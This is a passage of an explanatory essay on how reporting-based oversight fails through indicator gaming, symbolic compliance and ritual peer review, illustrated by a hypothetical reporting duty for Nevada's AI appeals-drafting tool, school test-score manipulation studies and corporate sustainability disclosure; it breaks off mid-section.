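# Indicator gaming and ritual peer review in reporting-based oversight of AI deployment

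## How oversight by reporting works, and three ways it fails

Reporting-based oversight relies mainly on what an organisation reports about itself. A legislature or regulator sets a goal, the organisation describes what it has done to meet it, and officials, outside groups or similar organisations compare the descriptions. Governments have used this method on schools, companies and one another, and many rules for deploying artificial intelligence (AI) now rely on it. It is attractive because an organisation knows its own work better than an inspector does, and a report costs less than an inspection. The drawback is that the organisation writing the report has the most reason to make the results look good.

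### A benefits agency and its annual report

One example comes from the US state of Nevada. When someone there appeals a decision on unemployment benefits, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing and writes a ruling. In 2024 the state's unemployment agency, the Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR), contracted with Google for a tool that reads the hearing record and drafts the ruling. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reported that, as first planned, the tool would recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim, and at least one referee would review each recommendation. Officials quoted in The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* said that drafting would take five minutes and human review another 10 to 30, compared with ten minutes to several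 hours without the tool. Under the contract, the tool's decisions must be correct nine times out of ten, as judged by state workers. In March 2026 the agency was still testing the tool on old appeals. In some tests it had cited the wrong Nevada law or missed part of the file. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said these faults had been fixed.

Suppose the state legislature also required DETR to report every year on how its referees oversee the tool. (This duty is hypothetical; the tool and the figures are real.) The report would pass through a five-step loop.

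The loop starts from a common goal, for instance that referees understand the drafts and correct the wrong ones. A goal this broad can cover both a tax office and a child-welfare service, whereas a fixed rule such as "twenty minutes per file" would suit one agency but not another. Because a case file doesn't show whether the referee understood it, the legislature adds an indicator, which is a number or category that stands for something that cannot be observed directly. An obvious candidate is the override rate, the share of an AI system's recommendations that human reviewers reject or change. It can be compared between agencies and from one year to the next.

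DETR then writes its local report, which should supply what the number does not show: which kinds of appeal go wrong, what referees check, and what the staff tried and gave up. Others need this insider knowledge. For example, DETR dropped a planned AI tool for invoicing because it did not deliver the promised benefits, and any agency about to buy something similar would want to know why. In the peer review, officials from agencies with comparable tools read the report and question its explanations. Nevada could build such a forum from a group of agency IT officials that already meets to discuss AI projects and their problems. Finally, if the reviews suggest that override rates are a poor measure of whether referees catch wrong drafts, the legislature and the agencies replace the measure or rewrite the goal.

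Nevada DETR has already described its own oversight in an award entry. *Transforming Public Service* (2025) describes a "human-in-the-loop" design in which referees keep full authority over every decision, and claims that response time fell by up to 75% and consistency improved significantly. It gives no figure for how often referees changed a draft. It also presents faster access to benefits as already achieved, which is hard to reconcile with the tool still being in testing the following spring. An award entry is a form of advertising, and perhaps nobody should hold it to a higher standard, but a supervisor who received only documents like this would learn almost nothing about how referees use the tool, despite learning a good deal about its design.

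### Experimentalist governance

The fullest theory of the loop comes from the legal scholar Charles Sabel and the political scientist Jonathan Zeitlin, who call it experimentalist governance. Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, define it by four elements:

1. Central and local units, together with outside stakeholders, provisionally set framework goals and the metrics for assessing progress towards them.
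2. Local units have broad discretion to pursue the goals in their own way.
3. In return, they report regularly on their performance and take part in a peer review that compares their results with those of others who use different means to the same ends.
4. The participants periodically revise the goals, the metrics and the decision procedures in response to the reviews.

Sabel and Zeitlin (2007) had stressed earlier, in *Learning from Difference*, that these are functions, not institutions, so a single peer-review exercise may assess national approaches, give civil society groups a chance to hold governments to account, and help redefine the objectives. They found the pattern across the European Union, in fields from drug authorisation to water quality, and in the Open Method of Coordination (OMC), a non-binding EU procedure that uses common objectives, indicators, national reports and peer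 review.

Sabel and Zeitlin's case for peers starts from a limit of ordinary accountability. Normally a principal, such as a legislature, instructs an agent, such as a ministry, and afterwards checks whether the agent did as told. That works only if someone knows the goal precisely enough to give instructions, or at least to recognise success. Often nobody does, and the participants find out what the problem is by working on it. Sabel and Zeitlin use a model by Nicolaides and colleagues in which the EU is the principal, the national authorities are its agents, and the EU has only a vague idea of what it wants. An authority that departs from its instructions may then find something the EU prefers to every option it had considered. A breach of the rule therefore doesn't show that the authority did badly, because the breach may be a reason to change the rule. The authority has to explain its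 choices to people who can judge the explanation, and in the model only its peers know enough to do that. Sabel and Zeitlin call this dynamic accountability, meaning accountability that anticipates changes in the rules while they are in use.

Oversight of an AI drafting tool seems to be a case of this kind. Nobody can yet specify how long a referee should spend on a draft, or which appeals should never go to the tool. A referee service in another state that has tried two answers to such questions can judge DETR's reasons better than a legislative committee with no such experience.

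Sabel and Zeitlin do not expect peer review to work by itself, because participants can ignore its recommendations without penalty and may treat it as a formality or manipulate the information they supply. Their main remedy is the penalty default, which they borrow from the contract scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner. Such a rule is useful because it draws out information. If the law makes a seller liable only for foreseeable losses, for example, a buyer with unusual risks has a reason to disclose them. In governance, the authority threatens to impose a rule that all participants fear more than any compromise, unless they set up a system to vouch for their information to one another and act on it. The European Commission did something similar in the Florence Electricity Forum, a body for negotiating cross-border electricity rules, when it periodically threatened to use its antitrust, merger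 and state-aid powers against members who blocked agreement. For the benefits agencies, an equivalent might be a ban on AI drafts in every state service unless the agencies vouch for each other's figures.

The clearest example of the loop correcting itself in *Learning from Difference* is the 1985 EU directive on environmental impact assessment. The Commission's periodic reports identified the failure to consider alternatives to a project as a major deficiency, and an amendment then required developers to describe the main alternatives they had studied. This shows that the procedure can revise itself, but not that it works. Sabel and Zeitlin also quote a critic who counted this directive among the worst implemented in European environmental law, and their account of the EU's water directive covers working groups, guidance documents and reporting duties, but not whether the rivers became cleaner.

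### Two things that no report can read off directly

Human oversight is people's ability to understand an AI system's outputs and to correct or stop them, and their practice of doing so. Both understanding and correction are hard to measure. A referee's signature looks the same whether the referee spent half an hour or ten seconds on the file, and an unchanged draft may mean that the draft was right or that nobody read it. Some faults also take more work to find than others. A referee who knows the statutes may spot a wrong citation at a glance, but has to go through the documents to notice that the tool has missed one.

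The override rate does not solve this, because a careful referee and a careless one can have the same rate. Suppose a tool only just meets the Nevada contract, so that 100 of every 1,000 drafts are wrong. A careful referee rejects 80 of the wrong drafts and no correct ones. A careless referee rejects 80 drafts at random, of which on average 8 are wrong and 72 correct. Both have an override rate of 8%, but the careful referee lets 20 wrong rulings through and the careless one lets through an average of 92. The accuracy figure in the contract is also unreliable, since it counts how often state workers agree with the tool. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, raised the worry with The Nevada Independent that workers may come to trust the tool too much. If they do, its measured accuracy will go up.

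AI dependence is how much worse a person or organisation would perform if the AI system were withdrawn. This can't be observed directly while the system is running. Heavy use is a poor guide, because one referee may consult the tool on every appeal and write equally good rulings without it, while another may use it only for the hard cases but be unable to handle those alone. Old performance figures are not much better, because caseloads and staff change. In its award entry, DETR recommends the tool as an aid for training new staff, and a referee who learned the job that way has no record of unaided work for comparison. State senator Skip Daly described how people become dependent: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

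Oversight and dependence also affect each other. Someone who could not have reached the ruling alone would probably struggle to see that the draft is wrong. Dependence also reduces the supervisor's leverage, because a threat to withdraw the tool loses credibility once the agency cannot manage without it.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Even if override rates were at first a reasonably good measure of referees' attention, there are two well-known reasons to doubt that they would remain so once a legislature acted on them.

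Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, came from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by targeting whichever measure of the money supply had shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart proposed that a regularity seen in past statistics is likely to break down once an authority tries to use it as a means of control. The regularities he had in mind were real, but, as Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, they depended on the institutions in place when the data were collected, and a new control regime changes those institutions. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the version most people quote, that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes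 a target.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, published *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* in 1976 (reprinted as Campbell, 2011). He wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the "corruption pressures" on it become, and the more likely the indicator is to distort and damage the very activity that it should be monitoring.

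Campbell counted this as two laws, and the second goes beyond Goodhart's. Under Goodhart's law, the indicator stops predicting what the authority cares about, which can happen without anyone cheating and without the thing itself getting worse. Campbell adds that the pressure can damage the activity being measured. His police example shows both harms. Where superiors judged a department by its clearance rate, the share of crimes solved, some officers distorted the statistic by not recording complaints they had not solved. Others undermined justice by bargaining with burglars, who received lighter sentences the more unsolved burglaries they confessed to, including, it seems, some they had not committed. Campbell also describes an employment office, which is closer to a benefits office. When it rated staff by cases handled, their interviews became hurried and ineffective; when it rated them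 by placements, they concentrated on the people who were easiest to place.

Neither law began as a tested result. *Goodhart's law* (2018) describes the original phrase as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation, and Campbell calls his own evidence mostly anecdotal. Both laws are best read as tendencies that grow stronger the more depends on the number. Campbell considered the Chicago census more trustworthy than the city's vote counts, although elections had far more safeguards, because votes decided jobs, money and power, while the census until recently had decided very little. Goodhart also notes that authorities that have set a target like to see it met, and may overlook manipulation so they can claim success. The legislature that chose the override rate therefore has its own interest in the reported figure.

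### Gaming, symbols and ritual

Three different things can go wrong with DETR's hypothetical report, and they call for different remedies.

Indicator gaming means improving the indicator without improving what it stands for, by legal or illegal means. Suppose the legislature treats an override rate below 5% as a sign of inattention. DETR's managers ask referees to reword a sentence in one draft in twenty, and count each rewording as a change. The rate rises to 5%, and every figure in the report is correct under the definition. The referees catch no more wrong rulings than before, and may catch fewer, because the rewording takes time. Inventing overrides would also be gaming, but an agency that decides what counts as a change rarely needs to do that.

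In symbolic compliance, an organisation adopts the required documents, posts or procedures without changing its practice. Here DETR appoints an oversight officer, issues a policy on human review, adds a confirmation box to the screen, and truthfully reports all three. The referees' caseload stays the same, so they tick the box and sign. The figures have not changed, so checking them would reveal no problem. Campbell described this pattern in American social programmes, where legislatures and executives produced "token or cosmetic efforts" meant to convince the public that they were acting. Symbolic compliance need not begin in bad faith. Sabel and Zeitlin, drawing on work about financial regulation, note that uniform standards often lead to "sham compliance" where local circumstances differ too much for everyone to meet them. An agency is in that position if it is told to give every draft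 a full review but has too few referees to do it.

Ritual peer review is mutual review that follows the prescribed procedure but does not test claims or change conduct. Officials from four other agencies visit DETR for two days, hear presentations, praise the confirmation box and recommend more training. None asks for a sample of rulings to compare with the hearing records. They all know that DETR's staff will review their agencies next year. The review takes place on schedule and its minutes are in order, but the reviewers miss both the reworded drafts and the unread ones, even though the theory of dynamic accountability holds that they are the people best qualified to notice them.

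The failures can reinforce one another in this way, but any of them can occur alone. Reviewers may barely examine an honest report, or they may carefully examine a figure that the agency has already manipulated. We therefore need to know which part of the loop produces each failure and what prevents it. School accountability, corporate sustainability reporting and the OMC each used parts of the same loop, under different pressures, before anyone asked a benefits agency to account for its AI.

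## What happens to a number when consequences depend on it: school accountability

American schools have left an unusually detailed record of what people do to a number when it has consequences for them. In the early 1990s a few states, including Texas and North Carolina, began to publish each school's results on standardised tests and to attach rewards and penalties to them. Five states had some form of school accountability in 1994, and 36 had it in 2000 (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016, *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*). The federal No Child Left Behind Act (NCLB) then required every state to test its pupils each year, rate schools on the results and intervene in schools that did not improve enough. Twenty years later, according to *Policy Dialogue* (2022), the approach was a core feature of American schooling, but there was no consensus on its merits.

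School staff controlled much of what went into a test score, even though it looks less like a self-report than a ministry's annual report does. In Chicago, teachers or administrators collected the answer sheets and "cleaned" them of stray pencil marks before sending them in. Texas schools could influence which pupils counted towards their rating, and New York's teachers graded their own school's exams.

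### Real effort and cosmetic effort

The standard explanation of what happens when consequences depend on a number comes from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), they studied an employer who wants several things from a worker, or one thing with several dimensions. They used the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores as an example.

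In a simplified example with invented numbers, a teacher divides 10 units of effort between two activities. Real effort, r, is teaching that pupils retain. Cosmetic effort, c, such as drilling the format of the questions, only raises the score. What the pupils learn equals r. The score equals r + 3c, because a unit of drill raises it three times as much as a unit of teaching.

| | Real effort (r) | Cosmetic effort (c) | Score (r + 3c) | Learning (r) |
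|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the score counts | 8 | 2 | 14 | 8 |
| Teacher switches to drill | 2 | 8 | 26 | 2 |
| Teacher works harder at both | 9 | 5 | 24 | 9 |

In the second row the score has nearly doubled, but pupils learn only a quarter of what they did before. This can happen even if the teacher is neither lazy nor dishonest. Suppose she values each unit of learning at v and receives a reward b for each point of the score. If she moves one unit of effort from teaching to drill, she loses v and gains 2b, because the score falls by one point from the lost teaching and rises by three from the drill. She keeps teaching as long as 2b is smaller than v. Once 2b exceeds v, every unit she moves to drill makes her better off, so a stronger incentive can produce less of the learning her employer wanted.

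For this reason, Holmström recommended weaker incentives where easily measured work competes with work that is hard to measure. According to MIT Sloan's account of his Nobel lecture, teachers on a fixed salary would divide their effort more evenly between improving test results and developing qualities such as creativity. Private firms seem to agree. Reformers promoted test-based accountability as a "business practice" just as economists were trying to explain why businesses so rarely tie pay to objective measures, an irony pointed out on VoxEU.

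In the third row of the table, total effort is no longer fixed. The pressure raises the teacher's effort from 10 units to 14, and her pupils learn more than before. Her score of 24 is almost the same as the 26 of the teacher who nearly stopped teaching. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell the two teachers apart, and most research on school accountability is an attempt to do so by other means.

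Checking whether scores still correlate with learning is not much help in detecting damage to teaching. Education Next gives the example of a district where every school spends three weeks on test preparation. Because all the schools do the same thing, differences in their scores remain a good guide to differences in what their pupils know, but every pupil loses three weeks of lessons. Campbell's law can hold here without Goodhart's, because the pressure has damaged the teaching even though the scores still rank the schools correctly.

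### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Drill is only one way a score can diverge from learning. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four, which both *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarise.

The *regressional* variant arises because the indicator and the goal are never perfectly correlated. A district that rewards its highest-scoring classes will reward some that were lucky on test day, and their scores will drop the following year though the teaching has not changed. *Embedded Agency* treats this as the easiest case, since anyone who knows roughly how noisy the scores are can adjust for the noise.

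In the *extremal* variant, pressure pushes people outside the range in which the correlation existed. A few practice papers may help pupils understand the questions, so in ordinary schools practice and knowledge go together. Data from ordinary schools don't show that this correlation can fail in a class that does practice papers all year.

In the *causal* variant, an action changes the indicator without affecting the goal, because the two were correlated for some other reason. Researchers have found schools that tried to feed pupils more calories on test days. A good lunch may help pupils concentrate for an afternoon, but it doesn't teach them the subject being tested.

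In the *adversarial* variant, someone deliberately games the indicator, as when a teacher changes wrong answers on pupils' answer sheets after the test.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. For a school district, this would mean that modest errors in scores are tolerable, even if they are common. But if a few classes can have scores unrelated to what their students know, those classes will be over-represented at the very top, where the rewards go.

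### Narrowed teaching

Researchers check whether a rise in scores reflects learning by comparing it with results on another test that covers similar content in a different format and has no consequences for the school. If pupils know more mathematics, both results should rise. In the pattern known as score inflation, results on the high-stakes test improve, often dramatically, while results on the other test improve slightly or not at all. Deming and colleagues cite Koretz and Barron (1998), Klein and colleagues on Texas (2000) and Jacob on Chicago (2005) for this pattern.

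In Texas, the most famous case, the pass rate on the eighth-grade mathematics exam rose from about 58% to 91% in six years, and the pass rate on the tenth-grade exam, which pupils had to pass to graduate, rose from 57% to 78%. People called this the "Texas miracle". Yet the state released the questions after every exam, the content stayed mostly the same from 1994 to 1999, and one analysis concluded that the test became easier between 1995 and 1998. The graduation exam tested mathematics at roughly an eighth-grade level by national standards, and pupils who passed it often struggled with the state's exam in first-year algebra.

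Narrowing what is taught is probably the hardest response to condemn, since a school that drops an untested topic may be doing what the state asked. Studies in several states found that schools moved time towards tested subjects and year groups. Whether pupils lose out depends on what they would otherwise have learned, which the state test does not cover.

### The choice of who counts

A school's pass rate depends on how many pupils pass and how many are counted. If 74 pupils in a year group of 100 would pass and the school exempts eight of the others, its pass rate rises from 74% to just over 80% (74 out of 92), even though no pupil has learned more. In Texas in 1998, that increase would have been enough to meet the standard for the second-highest rating.

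Schools did use this route. Cullen and Reback (2006) found that Texas schools classified weak pupils as eligible for special education, which at the time kept their scores out of the rating. Jacob, studying Chicago, and Figlio and Getzler also found that schools placed more pupils in special education under test pressure. In a separate study, Figlio reported that schools were especially likely to suspend disruptive pupils during official testing periods. Other researchers describe Texas schools that encouraged weak pupils to drop out or held them back in ninth grade to delay their tenth-grade exam.

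Most of these decisions are legal, and many are defensible individually, because a pupil who is failing mathematics may well need special education. The gaming is visible only when the decisions are looked at together. Deming and colleagues protected their study against it by assigning every pupil to the first high school that enrolled them and attributing all later outcomes to that school, even if the pupil moved. A supervisor could prevent some of this gaming in the same way, by fixing the list of pupils before the school knows who is likely to fail.

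### Attention to pupils near the threshold

Schools can also leave the list of pupils unchanged and choose which of them to focus on. When a rating depends on the share of pupils above a line, even a large improvement in a pupil's score doesn't raise the rating unless the pupil crosses the line. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, tested whether Chicago's schools responded to this incentive. They compared how achievement changed for pupils at different levels of achievement when the city introduced its own accountability rules in 1996 and when NCLB arrived in 2002.

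Both reforms produced noteworthy increases in reading and mathematics scores for pupils in the middle of the range. The weakest pupils did not score higher, and in their working paper Neal and Schanzenbach report only mixed evidence of gains among the strongest. The gains also shifted with the proficiency standard, which was stricter in some grades and years than in others. They conclude that the choice of standard determines how much time teachers give to pupils of different ability. In a press report that Neal and Schanzenbach quote in their slides, one teacher said, "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass."

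Unlike drill or exemption, this response produces real learning, and the middle group's gains might show up on a second test. The average over all pupils would then look good. Evaluators can see how the reform affected the weakest pupils only if they break the results down by where each pupil started.

### How Jacob and Levitt detected altered answers

Some staff falsified the results. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) found a way to estimate how often this happened without catching anyone in the act. They had every answer that Chicago pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on the city's annual multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000, along with each pupil's earlier and later scores. The data covered about 700,000 pupil-years in more than 40,000 classes. Their method has four steps.

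1. They look for gains that vanish. If a teacher has changed the answers, the class's scores jump and then disappoint the next year, because the pupils never learned the material. Each class receives a percentile rank for its gain this year and another for the same pupils' gain next year. The indicator is (rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)². A class at the 95th percentile this year and the 10th the next scores 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. One that follows the same jump with an average year scores 0.90 + 0.25 = 1.15.
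2. They look for odd patterns in the answers. Four measures go into this indicator: the least likely block of identical answers in the class; how closely the pupils' answers resemble each other overall; whether that resemblance is concentrated on certain questions; and whether pupils miss easy questions while getting hard ones right.
3. They work out how often both signs should coincide by chance. Among classes with unremarkable answer patterns, vanishing gains are only slightly more common where the answers look a little odder. Jacob and Levitt project this weak relationship into the range of very suspicious answers.
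4. They count the excess. In the most suspicious classes, vanishing gains are far more common than the projection allows, and they attribute the difference to cheating.

An estimated 3.4% to 5.6% of classes cheated on at least one of the four parts of the test in a given year, depending on the cut-offs used to identify cheating.

This is likely to be an underestimate. Jacob and Levitt tested the method by altering genuine answer sheets themselves, on the same principle as a planted error. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, the method caught 4% of cases. When they corrected six answers for half the class, it caught fewer than 60%, and it caught 34% when they scattered the changes instead of making them in a block. False accusations were rare, with a simulated good teacher who achieved the same improvement honestly being flagged 2% of the time. They also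 found no sign of cheating when they shuffled pupils into imaginary classes, where cheating as a group was impossible.

The best evidence came in the spring of 2002, when the school system let Jacob and Levitt retest more than 100 classes a few weeks after the official test, under conditions that ruled out cheating. They chose four groups of classes in advance. The first had large gains and suspicious answers. The second had suspicious answers but ordinary gains, a sign of a poor teacher covering up. The third had large gains and normal answers, and the fourth was chosen at random. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt 2002) gives a separate account of the experiment. The table shows average gains since the previous spring, in the test's standard score units.

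| Classes | Reading, official test | Reading, retest | Maths, official test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Ordinary gains, suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains, normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| Random classes (both subjects combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 12.2 |
| All Chicago classes | 14.3 | no retest | 16.9 | no retest |

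On the retest, the suspected cheats fell back to about the city average, and the classes in the second row turned out to have learned about half as much as a typical class. The good teachers' classes kept nearly all their gains. The retest vindicated those teachers, and a supervisor who treats every large improvement as suspect would have wronged them.

Teachers also cheated more where the incentives to do so were stronger. From 1996 a Chicago school went on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached national norms in reading, and soon afterwards pupils in certain grades had to meet a minimum score to move up. In classes one standard deviation below average, each of these policies raised the estimated rate of cheating by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points per test, from a base of 1.1%. In above-average classes, where the policies posed little threat, the rate did not change significantly.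 Teachers cheated most for pupils just below the national median, whose results could change the school's status. Even these incentives were mild, since the city did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation in those years.

The opportunity to cheat mattered at least as much. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. Classes that mixed two grades, and so took two tests with different correct answers, were 65% less likely to show signs of cheating.

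### New York, where kindness bent the scores

The Chicago case suggests that people falsify results when their school is under threat, but the New York case suggests that this may not always be the reason. Pupils in New York take the Regents exams, which decide whether they graduate and with which diploma. The important scores are 55 and 65 out of 100. Until 2012 most schools graded their own pupils' papers, including the essays, and state guidelines required a second look at mathematics and science papers that scored between 60 and 64. Stanford Graduate School of Education reports that pupils were five times as likely to get a 65 as a 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

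In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) measured how often graders inflated exam scores. They fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of scores, leaving out those near the cut-offs that a grader could easily have moved, and compared the curve with the actual counts. Between 2004 and 2010, graders had inflated about 6% of all core exams, and about 44% of those that would otherwise have fallen just short. Inflation occurred in every sizeable group of schools. The state centrally graded tests for younger pupils in the same city, and the distribution of those scores showed no jump at the pass mark.

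Dee and colleagues found no sign that pressure from school ratings explained the pattern. Graders had inflated 60% of the near-misses in 2001 and 2002, before either the federal or the city rating system existed, and 42% afterwards. Schools that the city rated D or F inflated about as many as schools rated A or B. In a randomised experiment that paid staff bonuses partly for exam results, schools with bonuses inflated slightly fewer than those without. The practice also tended to persist where the same teachers stayed and to fade where they left. Dee and colleagues think that teachers mostly wanted to spare pupils the consequences of a narrow failure, and that this had become a norm.

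Score inflation did help some pupils. An inflated score raised the probability of graduating by about 17 percentage points. But it also lowered the probability of completing the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10 points, apparently because pupils who had barely passed, with a teacher's help, lacked the grounding for harder courses.

The second look at papers between 60 and 64 is worth dwelling on, because the state had introduced it to make grading more accurate. A check that applies only to results just below the line can correct errors in one direction only. After newspapers exposed the pattern in early 2011, the state banned re-scoring, and inflation of near-misses fell that June from over 60% to between 13% and 17%. The city then tried out grading by teachers from other schools. In June 2012 inflation was indistinguishable from zero in the schools that took part and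 still about 12% in the rest. A year later, when every school had joined, it had disappeared. Nobody had to change the teachers' motives or lower the stakes for pupils. (Central grading might not have worked so well by itself; no school tried it without the ban on re-scoring.)

### Texas, where one system helped and harmed

Accountability may still improve schools. Several studies found gains on tests that carried no consequences. These gains are hard to explain as gaming alone, because drilling for the state exam should help little on other tests. Dee and Jacob (2011), who also helped expose the Regents scores, found such gains under NCLB. Deming and colleagues describe the overall evidence as inconsistent across grades and subjects, and they cite Dee and Jacob's study among those that found schools taking time from untested subjects.

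Deming and colleagues examined whether pupils were better off years later by measuring college attendance, degrees and earnings at 25, which a school cannot easily manipulate. They followed 887,713 pupils who entered Texas high schools between 1995 and 1999. Texas rated each school by the results of its weakest group of pupils in its weakest subject, nearly always mathematics. To avoid the lowest rating, "Low-Performing", a school needed 25% of each group to pass in 1995, and this threshold rose by five percentage points a year to 50% in 2000. The second-highest rating, "Recognized", required 70%, and later 80%.

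Because the required pass rate rose over time, Deming and colleagues could compare year groups in the same school, some at risk of missing the threshold and others safe. They estimated the school's risk by predicting each group's pass rate from pupils' eighth-grade scores and backgrounds. A group with a predicted pass rate of 35%, give or take a few points, had an even chance of meeting the requirement in 1997 and almost none in 1998, when it was 40%. As a check, they looked at groups of pupils that would have put the school at risk had they been large enough to count, and found an effect close to zero.

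For pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam, the results depended on which threshold their school was near.

| Pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam | School at risk of "Low-Performing" | School within reach of "Recognized" |
|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade maths on time | +4.7 points | no significant change |
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
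| Annual earnings at 25 | +$298 | −$748 |
| Newly placed in special education | −0.3 points | +2.4 points |

The same law and exam had opposite effects on the same kind of pupil, which Deming and colleagues explain by what schools had to do to raise their pass rates. Schools at risk of the lowest rating had on average 212 pupils in the year group, only 56% of whom had passed eighth-grade mathematics. These schools could not avoid the rating through exemptions alone, so they taught more mathematics, including courses beyond the level of the exam. Schools within reach of the "Recognized" rating were smaller, with 114 pupils and a pass rate of 84%, so a few exemptions could be enough. In those schools, the rate at which weak pupils entered special education more than doubled, from a base of about 2%, and the same pupils completed fewer mathematics courses.

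In terms of the multitask model, the multiplier on cosmetic effort varies between schools rather than staying fixed at 3. It is high where a school has to remove six pupils from the count and low where it has to remove a hundred. Before attaching consequences to an indicator, a legislature should identify the easiest way for each kind of organisation to move it, since this may differ between the weakest organisations and the nearly excellent ones.

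The study compares more pressure with less pressure inside one system, so it can't detect any effect that accountability had on all Texas schools alike. The explanation through special education and mathematics courses is also less secure than the effects themselves. It relies on the effects shrinking or vanishing once the analysis controls for those two factors, and pupils do not enter special education or advanced courses at random. But the gains at the lower threshold are real and appear in outcomes that nobody was rewarding, so a theory in which all pressure on indicators ends in manipulation can't explain them.

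### Audit tests, and why one test cannot do both jobs

College records and earnings take ten years to arrive. A supervisor who needs an answer sooner can use an audit test, a second measurement of the same thing with no consequences attached. American schools usually use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) for this. The federal government gives it to samples of pupils, and schools have little reason to prepare for it.

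The multitask example shows how such a test helps. Suppose that drill for the state exam helps little on the audit test, so that the audit score is r + 0.5c. The teacher starts at 9. If she switches to drill, she falls to 6, and if she works harder at both, she rises to 11.5. The state exam scores for these two cases were close, at 26 and 24. The audit test separates them, though it is also an imperfect measure of learning.

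The economist Derek Neal argued in 2013 that one test cannot both give teachers good incentives and measure pupils' progress. On this argument, even an improved state exam would need an audit. A test has to stay much the same for its scores to show whether pupils know more than those of five years ago. But teachers can learn to drill for a test that stays the same, as they could in Texas with its published questions and stable content. An exam that gives teachers a reason to teach the whole subject should be hard to predict, which makes its scores a poor measure of progress over time. The solution is to use two tests and attach rewards and penalties to only one of them.

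The arrangement has drawbacks besides the price of a second test. Pupils may not try hard when nothing depends on the result. An audit test can also miss benefits that exams don't measure. Deming and colleagues point to programmes for children that improved their adult lives even though the gains in test scores had faded. An audit test stays trustworthy only while the authorities do not reward good results on it. And because NAEP tests samples, it can show that a state's scores are inflated but not which schools inflated them. Identifying individual classes in Chicago required the answer sheets and a retest.

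## What firms choose to report: corporate sustainability disclosure

A sustainability report describes a company's effects on the environment, workers and society. The company can influence its results and often chooses much of what is measured. American schools could also influence their scores, but the state chose the exam. Marquis and Toffel's *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* dates the first sustainability reports to 1989. By 2008, nearly all of the 100 largest companies in Japan and Britain issued environmental reports, as did more than three-quarters of the largest American ones. Investors, corporate customers and campaigners read these reports, and rating agencies turn them into scores.

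### Choices that come before the numbers

Suppose an invented firm, Alder Chemicals, owns two modern plants and an old one. Before it can publish a figure for its carbon emissions, it has to decide what counts as part of the company, which is called the boundary choice. If Alder sells the old plant to Birch, one of its suppliers, and keeps buying everything the plant makes, the figures change as follows.

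| Tonnes of CO₂ a year | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Two modern plants | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Old plant | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Alder's reported direct emissions | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Total emissions | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Alder can truthfully report a 60% cut, although the atmosphere receives as much carbon as before. Carbon accounting partly guards against this by separating a firm's direct emissions (Scope 1) from emissions from the energy it buys (Scope 2) and emissions from its suppliers and customers (Scope 3). The old plant's 60,000 tonnes would reappear in Alder's Scope 3, if Alder reported it. Many rules have weaker requirements for Scope 3 than for the other two, even though it is usually the largest. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* cites an estimate that Scope 3 emissions are on average 11.4 times as high as Scopes 1 and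 2 combined. A firm with that ratio that reports only Scopes 1 and 2 leaves out about 92% of its footprint.

Alder also chooses how to calculate its emissions from electricity. If it buys 20,000 megawatt-hours from a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, it can report 8,000 tonnes. If it also buys enough certificates from a wind farm to cover that electricity, it can report zero, even if the power stations supplying its plants run as before.

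Alder then decides which topics are material, meaning important enough to report. A discharge that kills fish downstream but costs Alder nothing is material if the test is harm to others, but not if the test is the firm's own profit. Finally, Alder chooses the wording. A reader in 2030 could check whether it had kept the commitment "we will cut direct emissions by 30% from their 2020 level", but could not check "we aim to reduce our footprint substantially".

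None of these choices requires Alder to report a false number, and it may have good reasons for each. The evidence on how real firms choose is mixed, and part of it is surprising.

### Selective disclosure

Selective disclosure means publishing relatively harmless results and leaving out the damaging ones. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) measured this with data from Trucost, a company that works out from a firm's industries which pollutants and resources it should have figures for, and estimates the cost of the damage from each. They compared the share of these figures that the firm publishes with the share of its estimated damage that the published figures cover.

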